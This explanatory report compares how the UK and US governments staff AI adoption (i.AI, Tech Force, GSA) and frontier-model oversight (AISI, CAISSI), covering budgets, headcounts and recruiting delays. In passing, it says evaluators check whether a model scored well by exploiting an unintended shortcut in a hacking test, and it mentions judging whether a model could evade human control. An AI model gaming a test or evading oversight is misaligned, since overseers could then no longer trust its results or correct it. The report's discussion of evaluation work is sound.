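# Government hiring of AI specialists: using AI in the state versus overseeing frontier developers

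## What do governments hire AI specialists to do?

Governments hire specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) for two main purposes. Some build, buy or run AI systems for the state's own use, in council offices, tax authorities and armed forces. Others test, monitor or regulate frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. An advert for a government "AI engineer" or a minister's promise to bring in more AI experts can refer to either kind of work.

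Some of the loudest public concern about AI is about the most powerful models. In early December 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to pause advanced AI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). If such concern leads governments to hire more AI staff, how many of them will supervise frontier developers? The United Kingdom and the United States offer the best evidence, because each has both a unit that tests frontier models and programmes that use AI in government. Counting the staff in each group carefully requires first establishing what they do.

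### Adoption, frontier oversight and internal governance

Adoption means building, buying or running AI systems for a government's own services, administration or armed forces. An engineer at the UK's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which makes AI tools for public servants, has a typical adoption job. One i.AI tool, Minute, transcribes and summarises conversations to reduce the time staff spend on notes. i.AI tried it with 400 users in 22 local authorities, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. On its careers page, i.AI invites applicants to prototype, test with real users and "iterate at speed". An engineer working this way on a tool like Minute might start the week with complaints from council staff that the summaries leave out what a meeting decided. The engineer would have a new version by midweek, run it on old transcripts, and watch a few users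 try it on Friday. i.AI buys in the underlying language model, so it deals with the company that trained the model as a supplier.

Frontier oversight is government work to test, monitor or regulate frontier developers and their models. The US does most of its testing at a centre called CAISSI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists the duties of the cyber team, which include measuring how well models find software vulnerabilities, write exploits and automate the steps of an attack. An evaluator on such a team might spend two days building a practice network with a known flaw, then give a model hacking tools and let it attack the network many times. The evaluator would then read the logs, which takes longer than running the test, to check whether the model scored well by finding an unintended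 shortcut or badly because the practice network crashed. At the end of the week, the evaluator would write a memo for national security officials and perhaps speak with the developer, which may not have released the model yet.

Internal AI governance covers the checks on a government's own use of AI, such as impact assessments and military assurance. For example, when a team in a benefits agency wants to use a model to sort incoming claims, a reviewer reads the team's impact assessment, asks where the data came from, compares error rates between groups of claimants, and makes sure that a named official is responsible for the decisions. The reviewer then approves the project or sends it back.

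That job resembles oversight of frontier developers, in that the reviewer examines an AI system, writes about risk and can stop something from going ahead, but it covers the state's own use of AI. President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it describes accountability as a chain of command from the American people through the president to the "warfighter", with commanders, directors and agency heads answerable for meeting the obligations. If the Pentagon hired fifty people to enforce this, they would check whether a commander had used a model lawfully and whether someone answered for the result. It would not be their job to find out what a developer's next model can do, or whether it could help an amateur produce a pathogen, because the developer is not part of that chain of command. A state could govern its own use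 of AI flawlessly without anyone in it examining the frontier developers, so counting those fifty people as frontier oversight would overstate how much of it exists.

In practice, internal governance often supports adoption. The UK government, for example, ran a pilot that lent centrally funded experts to one of its showcase AI projects. The government's *Prime Minister's AI exemplars* credits the pilot with faster delivery and stronger "technical, evaluation, and governance foundations", and presents it as a way to scale up adoption.

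Job titles do not settle which kind of work a specialist does either. Both i.AI and its counterpart on the oversight side, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), employ evaluation engineers, but those at i.AI test whether a tool works for the civil servants who use it, while those at AISI test whether a model is dangerous in anyone's hands. Who has to act on the findings is a better guide. If it is a department that wants to deploy a tool, the work is adoption or internal governance. If it is the developer, or an official deciding what to do about the developer, the work is frontier oversight.

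The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from a think tank aligned with President Trump, divides the subject a little differently, into talent, adoption and "strategic foresight". It puts the US testing centre under foresight and has no separate heading for internal governance. Guidance on how to secure AI agents (systems that take actions such as running code or managing files) comes under adoption, because some agencies have put off using agents for lack of it. So a researcher at the testing centre who studies how attackers hijack agents may be helping the government oversee a developer and also helping the Department of Labor buy that developer's product.

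### The main bodies and their names

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that statutes keep the old wording until Congress changes them. In the industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, but a federal "SI engineer" may be someone who installs chatbots. The order also applies to job titles, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), but Giella found agencies still using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Counting federal vacancies before and after that September therefore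 requires searching for both terms.

The United Kingdom divides this work fairly cleanly between two units of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) helps government adopt AI. It has been part of the Government Digital Service since January 2025, when it merged with three other digital bodies, according to the UK government's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, handles frontier oversight. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how to make them safer.

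The American bodies are harder to place:

- **Tech Force** is a programme that the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, launched in December 2025 to place technologists in federal agencies for two years. OPM gave its purpose as modernising the government, so it counts as adoption, though not every modernisation project involves AI. The Commerce Department is among the hosts, and a single posting there could in principle turn out to be oversight.
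- **The General Services Administration (GSA)** buys goods and services for other agencies. It also counts as adoption: the head of its procurement arm welcomed Tech Force as an answer to the president's call to "fast-track AI adoption".
- **The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO)** is the Pentagon's adoption office. On its former website CDAO described its task as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. It straddles adoption and internal governance, because it also runs the Pentagon's programme for responsible use, but it does not supervise developers. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that its existing programmes continue.
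- **CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, does frontier oversight and several other things besides.

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* described as a shift of focus away from overall safety. It later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In March, NIST (2026) listed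 support for the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas, which is strictly speaking industry promotion rather than adoption or oversight.

Individual posts can also mix government use of AI with oversight of frontier developers. CAISSI's Applied Systems team studies how much AI raises productivity, and its Partnerships team both writes guidelines for agencies that want to deploy agents and manages agreements with developers. Oversight also extends beyond CAISSI, which shares its evaluation work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for coordinated action across agencies on the security problems that advanced AI raises. CAISSI's headcount is therefore a poor estimate of the number of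 people working on frontier oversight in the American government, because it includes work in both teams that isn't oversight and leaves out staff at other agencies.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It also has other units that promote AI research and industry in Europe.

### How to read staffing figures

An authorised post is one for which someone has approved the money or given permission to recruit. A hired person has accepted an offer, and an onboarded person has cleared the checks and started work. Officials and journalists use all three as measures of "hiring", but the numbers can differ widely. Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, and its organisers planned cohorts of 1,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. By mid-November 2026 it had onboarded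 about 500 engineers, as Robles reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gave the same number and reported that it was about half the initial goal. Because placements last two years, the combined total of all cohorts will eventually exceed the number of people still working in the programme.

Headcounts also differ in which staff they include. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence says it has about 60 people, including designers, delivery managers, operations staff and civil service strategists. AISI's figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff and leaves out its policy, operations and strategy teams. Comparing the two figures therefore makes AISI look smaller relative to i.AI than it is. The distortion is larger when the figure is a whole agency's hiring target. GSA's procurement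 arm aims to hire 1,000 people, many of them at entry level (Robles, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*, 2026). These are employees of every kind, so it would be a mistake to count them all as AI specialists, even though some of them will buy AI.

Official headcounts usually leave out contractors. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence, but its engineers are on Palantir's payroll, not CDAO's. Some oversight work is also done outside government, by researchers who receive AISI grants. But governments buy much of the AI they use, so official headcounts probably understate adoption more than oversight. The Pentagon's staffing has also become harder to check. Vincent reported that the renamed office's website lists only two leadership positions and no longer shows who holds the others.

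It is fair to compare one unit with another, or one whole government with another, but misleading to compare a single oversight unit with every adoption post in the state, or the reverse. Oversight tends to be concentrated in a single specialist body, while adoption is spread over dozens of departments, each with its own data scientists and suppliers. Comparing AISI with i.AI therefore overstates oversight's share of the whole government's AI work, because i.AI is a small part of British adoption. Existing staff and new recruits should also be counted separately, since a unit that already has its people may recruit nobody for a year. In September 2026 all six CAISSI teams said they were not hiring, but a lack of vacancies does not show whether a unit is full or short of money.

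### Why the number can matter more than the share

The percentage of government AI staff who do frontier oversight shows where the next hire is likely to go. It is a weaker guide to whether oversight is adequate, because the two kinds of work, overseeing frontier developers and using AI in government, grow for different reasons.

The work of adopting AI grows with the size of the state, because every council that takes up a transcription tool needs someone to install it, train the users and deal with faults. The amount of oversight work depends on how many companies train frontier models, how often they release them and how many kinds of danger need testing. One good evaluation of a model's hacking ability serves the whole country, and allied governments can use it too. Oversight can therefore grow while its share of AI staff shrinks. If a government with 1,000 AI staff, 100 of them in oversight,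 hires 2,000 more and assigns 50 of those to oversight, the share falls from 10% to 5% while the number of oversight staff rises from 100 to 150. The falling share should worry people concerned about frontier developers only if the adoption jobs took people or money that oversight would otherwise have had.

A unit can also have a respectable share of the government's AI specialists and still be too small to do its job. A specialist in biological risk cannot stand in for one in cyberattacks, and neither can easily judge whether a model would evade human control. Each subject needs at least a few people, and with fewer it goes uncovered, whatever the unit's share. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. Ten more evaluators at a body that size could determine whether a whole class of risk is tested at all, while ten more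 engineers would make little difference to the government's effort to adopt AI.

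## How does the United Kingdom divide its AI staff?

AISI, the British body that tests frontier models, is considerably larger than its American counterpart. Its technical staff alone outnumber the whole of i.AI, the specialist unit for using AI in government. That counts against the idea that adoption always takes most of the talent, but AI specialists also work in many other parts of the British state, and a count across all of them would almost certainly find more working on adoption than on oversight.

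AISI began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). i.AI began and first recruited in the Cabinet Office, then moved to DSIT after the change of government in July 2024. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) noted that this raised questions about where the Government Digital Service, i.AI's parent body, would sit. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that by September ministers had admitted that parts of the old department still had no department to move to. At the end of November AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT. Most of the figures for the two units come from the two years before the merger, when both were recruiting within DSIT.

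### i.AI missed its target

Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched i.AI in November 2023 to make the civil service more productive. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported that he had in mind tools such as "AI red boxes", software that would summarise official papers so that civil servants did not have to. In February 2024 he promised a team of 70.

Sixteen months later, i.AI had 46 people. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the unit had spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, including £3.7 million on salaries. Replying to a freedom of information request, DSIT blamed the shortfall mainly on "delays in recruitment". But it also said it did not "recognise these claims about hiring issues", according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which summarised the newspaper's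 findings. The freedom of information reply deserves more weight because it was a formal disclosure about a specific sum, whereas the department made the denial while defending itself in the press.

DSIT as a whole also underspent that year, by £735.5 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). That was roughly 5% of its budget, compared with 58% for i.AI.

Missing salaries explain only part of that gap. The average i.AI salary in 2024-25 was £67,300, or about £87,000 with the employer's pension contribution. At that rate, the 24 missing people would have cost about £2.1 million of the £7 million that i.AI did not spend, so a full team of 70 would probably still have left several million pounds unspent. "Delays in recruitment" could still be a fair description if a full team would also have bought more computing and outside help, or if the budget assumed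 better-paid engineers.

i.AI does not seem to have lacked applicants. Its recent adverts had drawn nearly 250 applications, according to an unnamed person whom the Financial Times described as familiar with the matter. If that is right, either too few of the applicants were good enough or i.AI took too long to choose them and get them started. The department's own explanation, that it wanted "the very best talent" and that this takes time, fits both.

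The unit has since grown, but not to 70 people. In *How to build an AI team in government*, Wani (2026) put it at "60-ish" people in September 2026 and cited a job advert offering an AI engineer a salary of £105,000 to £115,000. Wani estimated that, with pension and overheads, the engineer costs the government £163,000 to £178,000 a year. A consultant from a Big Four accountancy firm would cost £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days' work. Slow hiring can therefore cost the government money if a department pays consultants to do the job in the meantime.

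Wani calls i.AI a success, but this is partly an insiders' verdict. Wani was summarising a draft playbook whose writers include Wani and Liam Wilkinson. The California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (2026) identifies Wilkinson as i.AI's head of AI incubation. The verdict doesn't contradict the Financial Times, because a team can build useful tools and still be a third below its planned size.

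i.AI has also changed how it looks for people. In 2026 it advertised two posts in a "founding sourcing team", describing the work in its advert *Sourcing Partner* as a new headhunting function. A unit with plenty of applicants would have little reason to set up headhunting unless it was missing the people it most wanted.

### AISI grew faster, with far more money

AISI had a more powerful sponsor in Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. In 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and he recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating. That November he announced the institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. A team was already at work by then, and had recruited an advisory board and professors from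 Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to a progress report it published, and had more than 30 by May 2024. DSIT's annual accounts for 2025-26 put AISI's technical staff at more than 100 (DSIT, 2026), about triple the number two years earlier. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which probably included only technical staff. i.AI took more than a year to grow from 46 people to about 60.

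The AI Security Institute reports on its website that its funding is £66 million per financial year. According to its accounts, DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, an average of £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had £360 million in backing. That was before the Treasury's announcement, so it must be a different total, even though £240 million and £120 million also add up to £360 million.

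On the published figures, AISI's headcount is less than twice i.AI's, although its £66 million budget is five and a half times i.AI's £12 million for 2024-25. Headcount is the better measure of how the two units divide the available specialists, because most of AISI's budget does not pay for technical staff. AISI pays at most £145,000 to anyone below its senior leaders. If 100 people all earned that, their salaries and pensions would come to about £19 million, leaving some £47 million for other staff, computing and research grants.

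### Across the whole government, adoption is larger

The relevant comparison for judging whether Britain can staff an oversight body is between AISI and i.AI. Finding out where the British state's AI engineering jobs are requires a count across the whole government, which no official figure provides. DSIT tracks the percentage of civil servants in "digital, data and technology" roles, but that category doesn't separate AI jobs from the rest.

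A rough estimate is still possible. DSIT reported that the government wants one in 10 civil servants to be in technology and digital roles by 2030. The civil service employs about half a million people, so the target implies around 50,000 such posts. Most of these people will look after websites, databases and payment systems, but if only one in 500 worked on AI, that would be about 100 people, as many as AISI's technical staff. i.AI alone has 60 staff, though they include designers and managers. The other departments would need only about 40 more between them, and they very likely have that many. Councils, the health service and the armed forces also use AI but are outside the civil service, so they would add to the total.

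In 2025-26 DSIT spent £554 million on a budget line for modernising the work of government, more than eight times AISI's yearly funding. Much of that money had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how large a digital workforce adoption projects can draw on. i.AI is a small part of the Government Digital Service, which made up two of the six groups DSIT organised itself into in April 2026. Departments already use Redbox, which summarises official documents, and Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations. CustomerFirst, a new unit, is rebuilding public services from end to end, beginning with those of the driver licensing agency.

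The AI Opportunities Action Plan, launched in January 2025, is the main official programme behind this. A year later the government had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions, according to DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. That count is a poor guide to the number of jobs, because many of the plan's achievements, such as zones for data centres and £1 billion for more research computing, need few AI specialists on the government's payroll.

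Individual projects give a better idea of the demand for staff. From January 2027, a team of i.AI engineers will spend a year working in the Liverpool City Region's Combined Authority and its six councils, building tools to guide 16 to 24-year-olds into jobs and training. The government hopes to work with England's other mayoral authorities too, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026). With a staff of 60, i.AI cannot send teams to many regions and keep up its work for central departments, so either it or the regions will have to hire more people.

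Recruitment figures miss some of the growth in staff working on AI adoption, because some of them are existing civil servants who have been trained in AI. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* describes a nine-month fellowship that trained 20 civil servants, including in how to judge whether a tool is having the effect its users wanted. That is a third as many people as i.AI employs.

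Demand for these skills also seems to exceed supply. Throughout 2025-26, DSIT listed a shortage of digital skills as a principal risk to its aim of modernising public services. In March 2025 the House of Commons public accounts committee had warned that the public sector was not ready for a big expansion of AI, partly because it struggled to recruit and keep staff. Adoption work may therefore account for both the most AI posts in the British government and the most vacancies.

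Even the money that ministers describe as "AI security" goes mostly to work outside AISI. The October 2026 package contained £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI gets 29% of the total for these four items. Much of the rest will pay for AI systems that detect outbreaks or defend networks. The people who build these systems for the state will be working on adoption, even though they deal with some of the same dangers as AISI's evaluators.

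AI adoption now also has a sponsor close to the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) described it as putting AI "at the very centre of government" for the first time. Its head is a director general, one of the most senior civil service ranks, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce backs i.AI's project in Liverpool.

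### Why AISI hired well

AISI grew faster than i.AI, but The New York Times reported that AISI also found recruiting a challenge. i.AI looks worse partly because Dowden publicly set it a target, which it missed. AISI's faster growth is usually attributed to political backing, pay, mission and computing resources. All four explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly what AISI tells applicants and what its staff tell reporters, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

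AISI has had political backing since a prime minister founded it, and its funding has survived two changes of prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister. At the end of November 2026, its directors wrote directly to the current prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI evidently thinks this access attracts people, because it mentions "direct lines to No. 10" in job adverts (e.g. AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, 2026). But i.AI's sourcing advert makes almost the same offer, promising work "backed directly by No10", so access can't explain much of the difference between the two units. The difference is probably due to AISI's larger budget from the start, which a prime minister can arrange more easily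 than a deputy can.

Pay explains less of the division between AISI and i.AI than it first seems to. The government let both units pay above ordinary civil service salaries. AISI pays up to £145,000, about four times the civil service median of £35,680, and i.AI's average was nearly double that median. But a maximum can't be compared directly with an average, and i.AI's recent adverts for engineers, at up to £115,000, suggest the gap for similar jobs is modest. Both units pay far less than the AI companies. OpenAI's software engineers start on about $238,000, according to the salary-tracking site Levels, and many AISI staff gave up packages worth millions. Higher pay probably let people who already wanted to join AISI afford to do so, which can settle the decision for someone with a London mortgage.

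The best evidence that mission attracts people to AISI is what they gave up, which is more convincing than a survey answer about wanting to do good. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value had risen from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by the time Hogarth spoke to the New York Times. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Some of their colleagues called their time there a "tour of duty". However, these examples come only from people who accepted, and the specialists who turned AISI down might well have cited salary. i.AI can also appeal to public spirit, and the 250 applications suggest that it did so with some success.

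Computing resources and access to models set AISI apart more clearly. It has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and it can test leading models before their release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Researchers can study the newest systems in few other places besides the companies that make them. i.AI builds tools on models that anyone can buy, so an engineer could do similar work at a bank or a software firm for more money. This explanation best fits the difference between the units, though no survey of recruits confirms it.

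Hiring leaders early may also have helped AISI recruit. It brought them in from OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 and from Google DeepMind and Oxford by the following February, and much of its early growth in researchers came over the same months. Well-known scientists attract others who want to work with them, and they can quickly tell which applicants are good. AISI drew on this appeal in October 2024, when its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, published an article on why he had joined and why other technical people should. It had also announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, partly to recruit there.

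i.AI may soon provide something close to a test of these explanations. It now advertises six-figure salaries for engineers, has started a headhunting team and has a taskforce beside the prime minister behind one of its main projects, but its work remains much the same. If it passes 70 people in the next year or so, then pay, political support and effort in recruiting probably explain a good part of AISI's lead. If it stays near 60 with money to spare, the work itself is the likelier reason, and other governments would find it harder to copy AISI by raising salaries alone.

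## How does the US civilian government divide its AI staff?

The US civilian government has more specialists working on adopting AI than on testing frontier models, whereas in Britain the testing unit outgrew the specialist adoption unit. Tech Force, the programme that places technologists in federal agencies, brought in about 500 engineers in its first year. CAISSI, the centre that tests frontier models, probably has between 20 and 45 people, and none of its teams was recruiting in the autumn of 2026. Both figures are rough measures of the staff assigned to each task, but the gap is wide enough that most corrections would not close it.

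### Tech Force started slowly and then sped up

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) planned to hire about 1,000 people a year for Tech Force, for terms of up to two years, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Most would be early in their careers, with skills in software, AI, cybersecurity, data analysis or managing technical projects. OPM wanted a pilot group at work by spring 2026, reportedly from March, and the full first cohort of 1,000 by September, so the target can't fairly be judged before then.

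That was ambitious by federal standards. LawAI compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a similar scheme for young technologists that had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

OPM began offering Tech Force candidates to agencies around April. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and "just about 500" by 17 November. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that day that the programme was "going really well", FedScoop reported. Between June and November, nearly 90 people started each month. At that pace Tech Force would reach 1,000 in about May 2027, eight months late, though it would still be by far the largest scheme of its kind.

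In May, 190 of the 200 Tech Force hires were still waiting to start, which suggests that the early delay came after the offer. OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, but each agency has to hire them, pay their salaries and put them through its own checks. Tech Force uses a hiring authority called Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the formal rating and ranking of applicants that makes ordinary federal hiring take about 100 days, but it doesn't shorten the steps after the offer. A security clearance typically takes two to six months, sometimes longer. Agencies can let people start on an interim clearance, but LawAI found that they do so unevenly. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, complained at a panel in June that onboarding is slow even when Tech Force finds the candidates.

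Pete Waterman, who runs the General Services Administration's programme for approving cloud services, offered a different explanation in August. Waterman wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference, the legal advantage former members of the armed forces have in federal hiring, had made it difficult to hire for Tech Force. Waterman was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post. If Waterman was right, the problem arose before candidates received offers, which would help explain why OPM had 200 hires in May and not 600. There is little other evidence to test the claim against.

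Funding may also have mattered, because Congress gave Tech Force no money of its own. An agency that wants an engineer has to find the salary in its existing budget. The older Presidential Management Fellows programme shows how this can go wrong. OPM chose the finalists, and agencies decided whether to hire them, paying OPM an $8,000 premium for each one they took. About half the finalists in the ten years before the programme ended in 2025 never got a federal job. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies are "hungry for this talent" and that Tech Force will hit its goal. The rise since June is better evidence of demand than that statement.

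OPM has since made technical recruiting a priority well beyond Tech Force. In August 2026 it told agencies to put technical recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early-career workers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026). Kupor, who is in charge of the main adoption hiring programme, is also one of four officials whom President Trump chose to lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). He therefore also has a role in making the administration's AI policy.

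### Where the 500 engineers went

OPM does not appear to have published a breakdown by agency. Robles describes the engineers as working "across various agencies", which does not show how many build AI systems and how many repair old databases.

An unknown number of the 500 are outside the civilian government. The Pentagon recruits through its own branch of Tech Force, called War Force (Graham, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026). One current Tech Force advert, OPM's *Mission Engineer*, is mainly for the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), though other agencies may hire from it. NASA has had a branch since March, and Kupor plans more for individual departments.

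No public evidence shows that any of them went to frontier oversight. Tech Force advertises projects in AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. Early in 2026, LawAI pointed out that this list omitted testing and monitoring AI models. It argued for adding such work, partly because it might attract strong applicants who can't easily do it elsewhere. A placement at CAISI is possible in principle, but none of its teams were recruiting by September, so it seems unlikely that more than a handful got in.

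The programme's links with industry would make such placements awkward anyway. About 30 companies have agreed to support Tech Force, including OpenAI, Google's public sector arm, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They can offer training and mentors, nominate their own employees and promise to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs. OPM expects the experienced engineering managers to come mostly from these companies. Nominees have to resign or take unpaid leave, but OPM expects they can usually keep their unvested company shares.

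An engineering manager on leave from OpenAI who is due to receive company shares for another two years could modernise a benefits system with little difficulty, but would have a conflict of interest in deciding which company's chatbot to buy. Testing OpenAI's next model for CAISI would be close to impossible, because federal ethics rules bar employees from official work that could unduly benefit them financially. Recruits straight from university have no such conflict, but they have less of the experience that a small testing team needs.

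### Buying AI changes which specialists agencies need

The civilian government also adopts AI by buying commercial models, not only through Tech Force. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, can give far more officials access to a model than 500 engineers could. Under its OneGov strategy, which began in April 2025, GSA negotiates prices and terms once, and the whole government can then order on those terms. In August 2025, it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can use several companies' models for chat and administrative work. In March and April 2025, the president ordered agencies to consolidate their buying in GSA and to choose commercial products wherever practicable.

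GSA also administers the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money for new systems to modernise the government's own technology. The fund lent CAISSI, the oversight centre, $10 million over two years. The loan's purpose included the "secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government", according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. The fund provided about a third of the centre's money in 2026.

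Agencies that buy AI probably need fewer engineers to build it. A department that gets its chatbot from USAi, for example, doesn't need a team to make one. But someone still has to work out what the department needs, compare the offers, settle who owns the data, test the product and keep checking it once it is in use. Much of this work requires technical training, and agencies don't have enough people with it.

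The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The review covered 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. It drew on 44 contracts and agreements and on interviews with the officials involved and with officials at the Commerce Department. Officials at all five agencies said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it harder to buy AI.

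Officials who say they need more staff are hardly unusual. What gives the complaint weight is that several of them could point to what had gone wrong:

- At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help decide benefits claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing between vendors.
- At the agency that defends civilian networks, a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts delayed the purchase of a system that detects unusual network activity.
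- The Federal Emergency Management Agency failed to secure certain data rights for a tool that assesses disaster damage, and then could not share the results with other federal and state bodies.
- For a different tool, which helps communities plan for hazards, the same agency saved time by using an existing contract and found that it could not make the vendor test the product after the award.

Only the first two are plainly shortages of technical people. The others are mistakes or compromises over contract terms, which a good lawyer or contracting officer might have avoided without knowing much about AI. So agencies need mixed teams, and guidance from the president's budget office tells them to bring together people who know about buying, security, privacy, law and data.

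A few people who understand how companies price AI could save the government many times their salaries in a single large negotiation. In the most striking example from GAO's sample, a vendor proposed AI licences for a new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost the Army more than $500 million annually. Army officials turned the proposal down. Although this example is military, civilian agencies face the same uncertainty about prices.

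GSA's bulk buying may reduce the need for some of these specialists. Most of the contracts the auditors read predate OneGov, and if GSA negotiates good terms on data and testing, a small agency may not need its own specialist in either. GSA also runs performance tests on leading models for USAi, partly to find out whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. Every agency can benefit from these general tests, but they cannot show whether a model sorts one department's claims correctly. In its guidance, the budget office says agencies should test with data that the vendor has not seen and that resembles what the system will handle in use, and only the department has that data. Officials at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, told the auditors that no universal test of AI exists yet.

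Agencies also acquire AI they didn't ask for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor had added a chatbot to it. Agencies don't plan evaluation posts for products like that, but someone should still check whether the chatbot's answers are right and whether they get worse over time.

Buying AI therefore seems to shift demand from people who build it to people who buy and evaluate it, with slightly fewer technical staff needed overall. The size of the new demand is unknown. If each of the 24 largest federal agencies needed five people to test what it buys, that would be 120 posts, several times CAISI's likely staff. These would still be adoption jobs, because testing a model on office work would not show whether it could help someone make a nerve agent.

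### CAISSI has little money and no published headcount

CAISI's job is to check for that kind of danger. Congress gave the centre $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was part of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Some of the other $45 million supports measurement work that can inform oversight, so $10 million somewhat understates what NIST spends on understanding AI models.

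The modernisation loan brought CAISI's funds for 2026 to about $15 million, which explains why comparisons with its British counterpart differ. ABC News started from $10 million and put the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* started from $15 million and put it at almost six times CAISI's.

The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September 2026. CAISI's funds fell by about a third the next day, unless it had some of the loan left or found new money.

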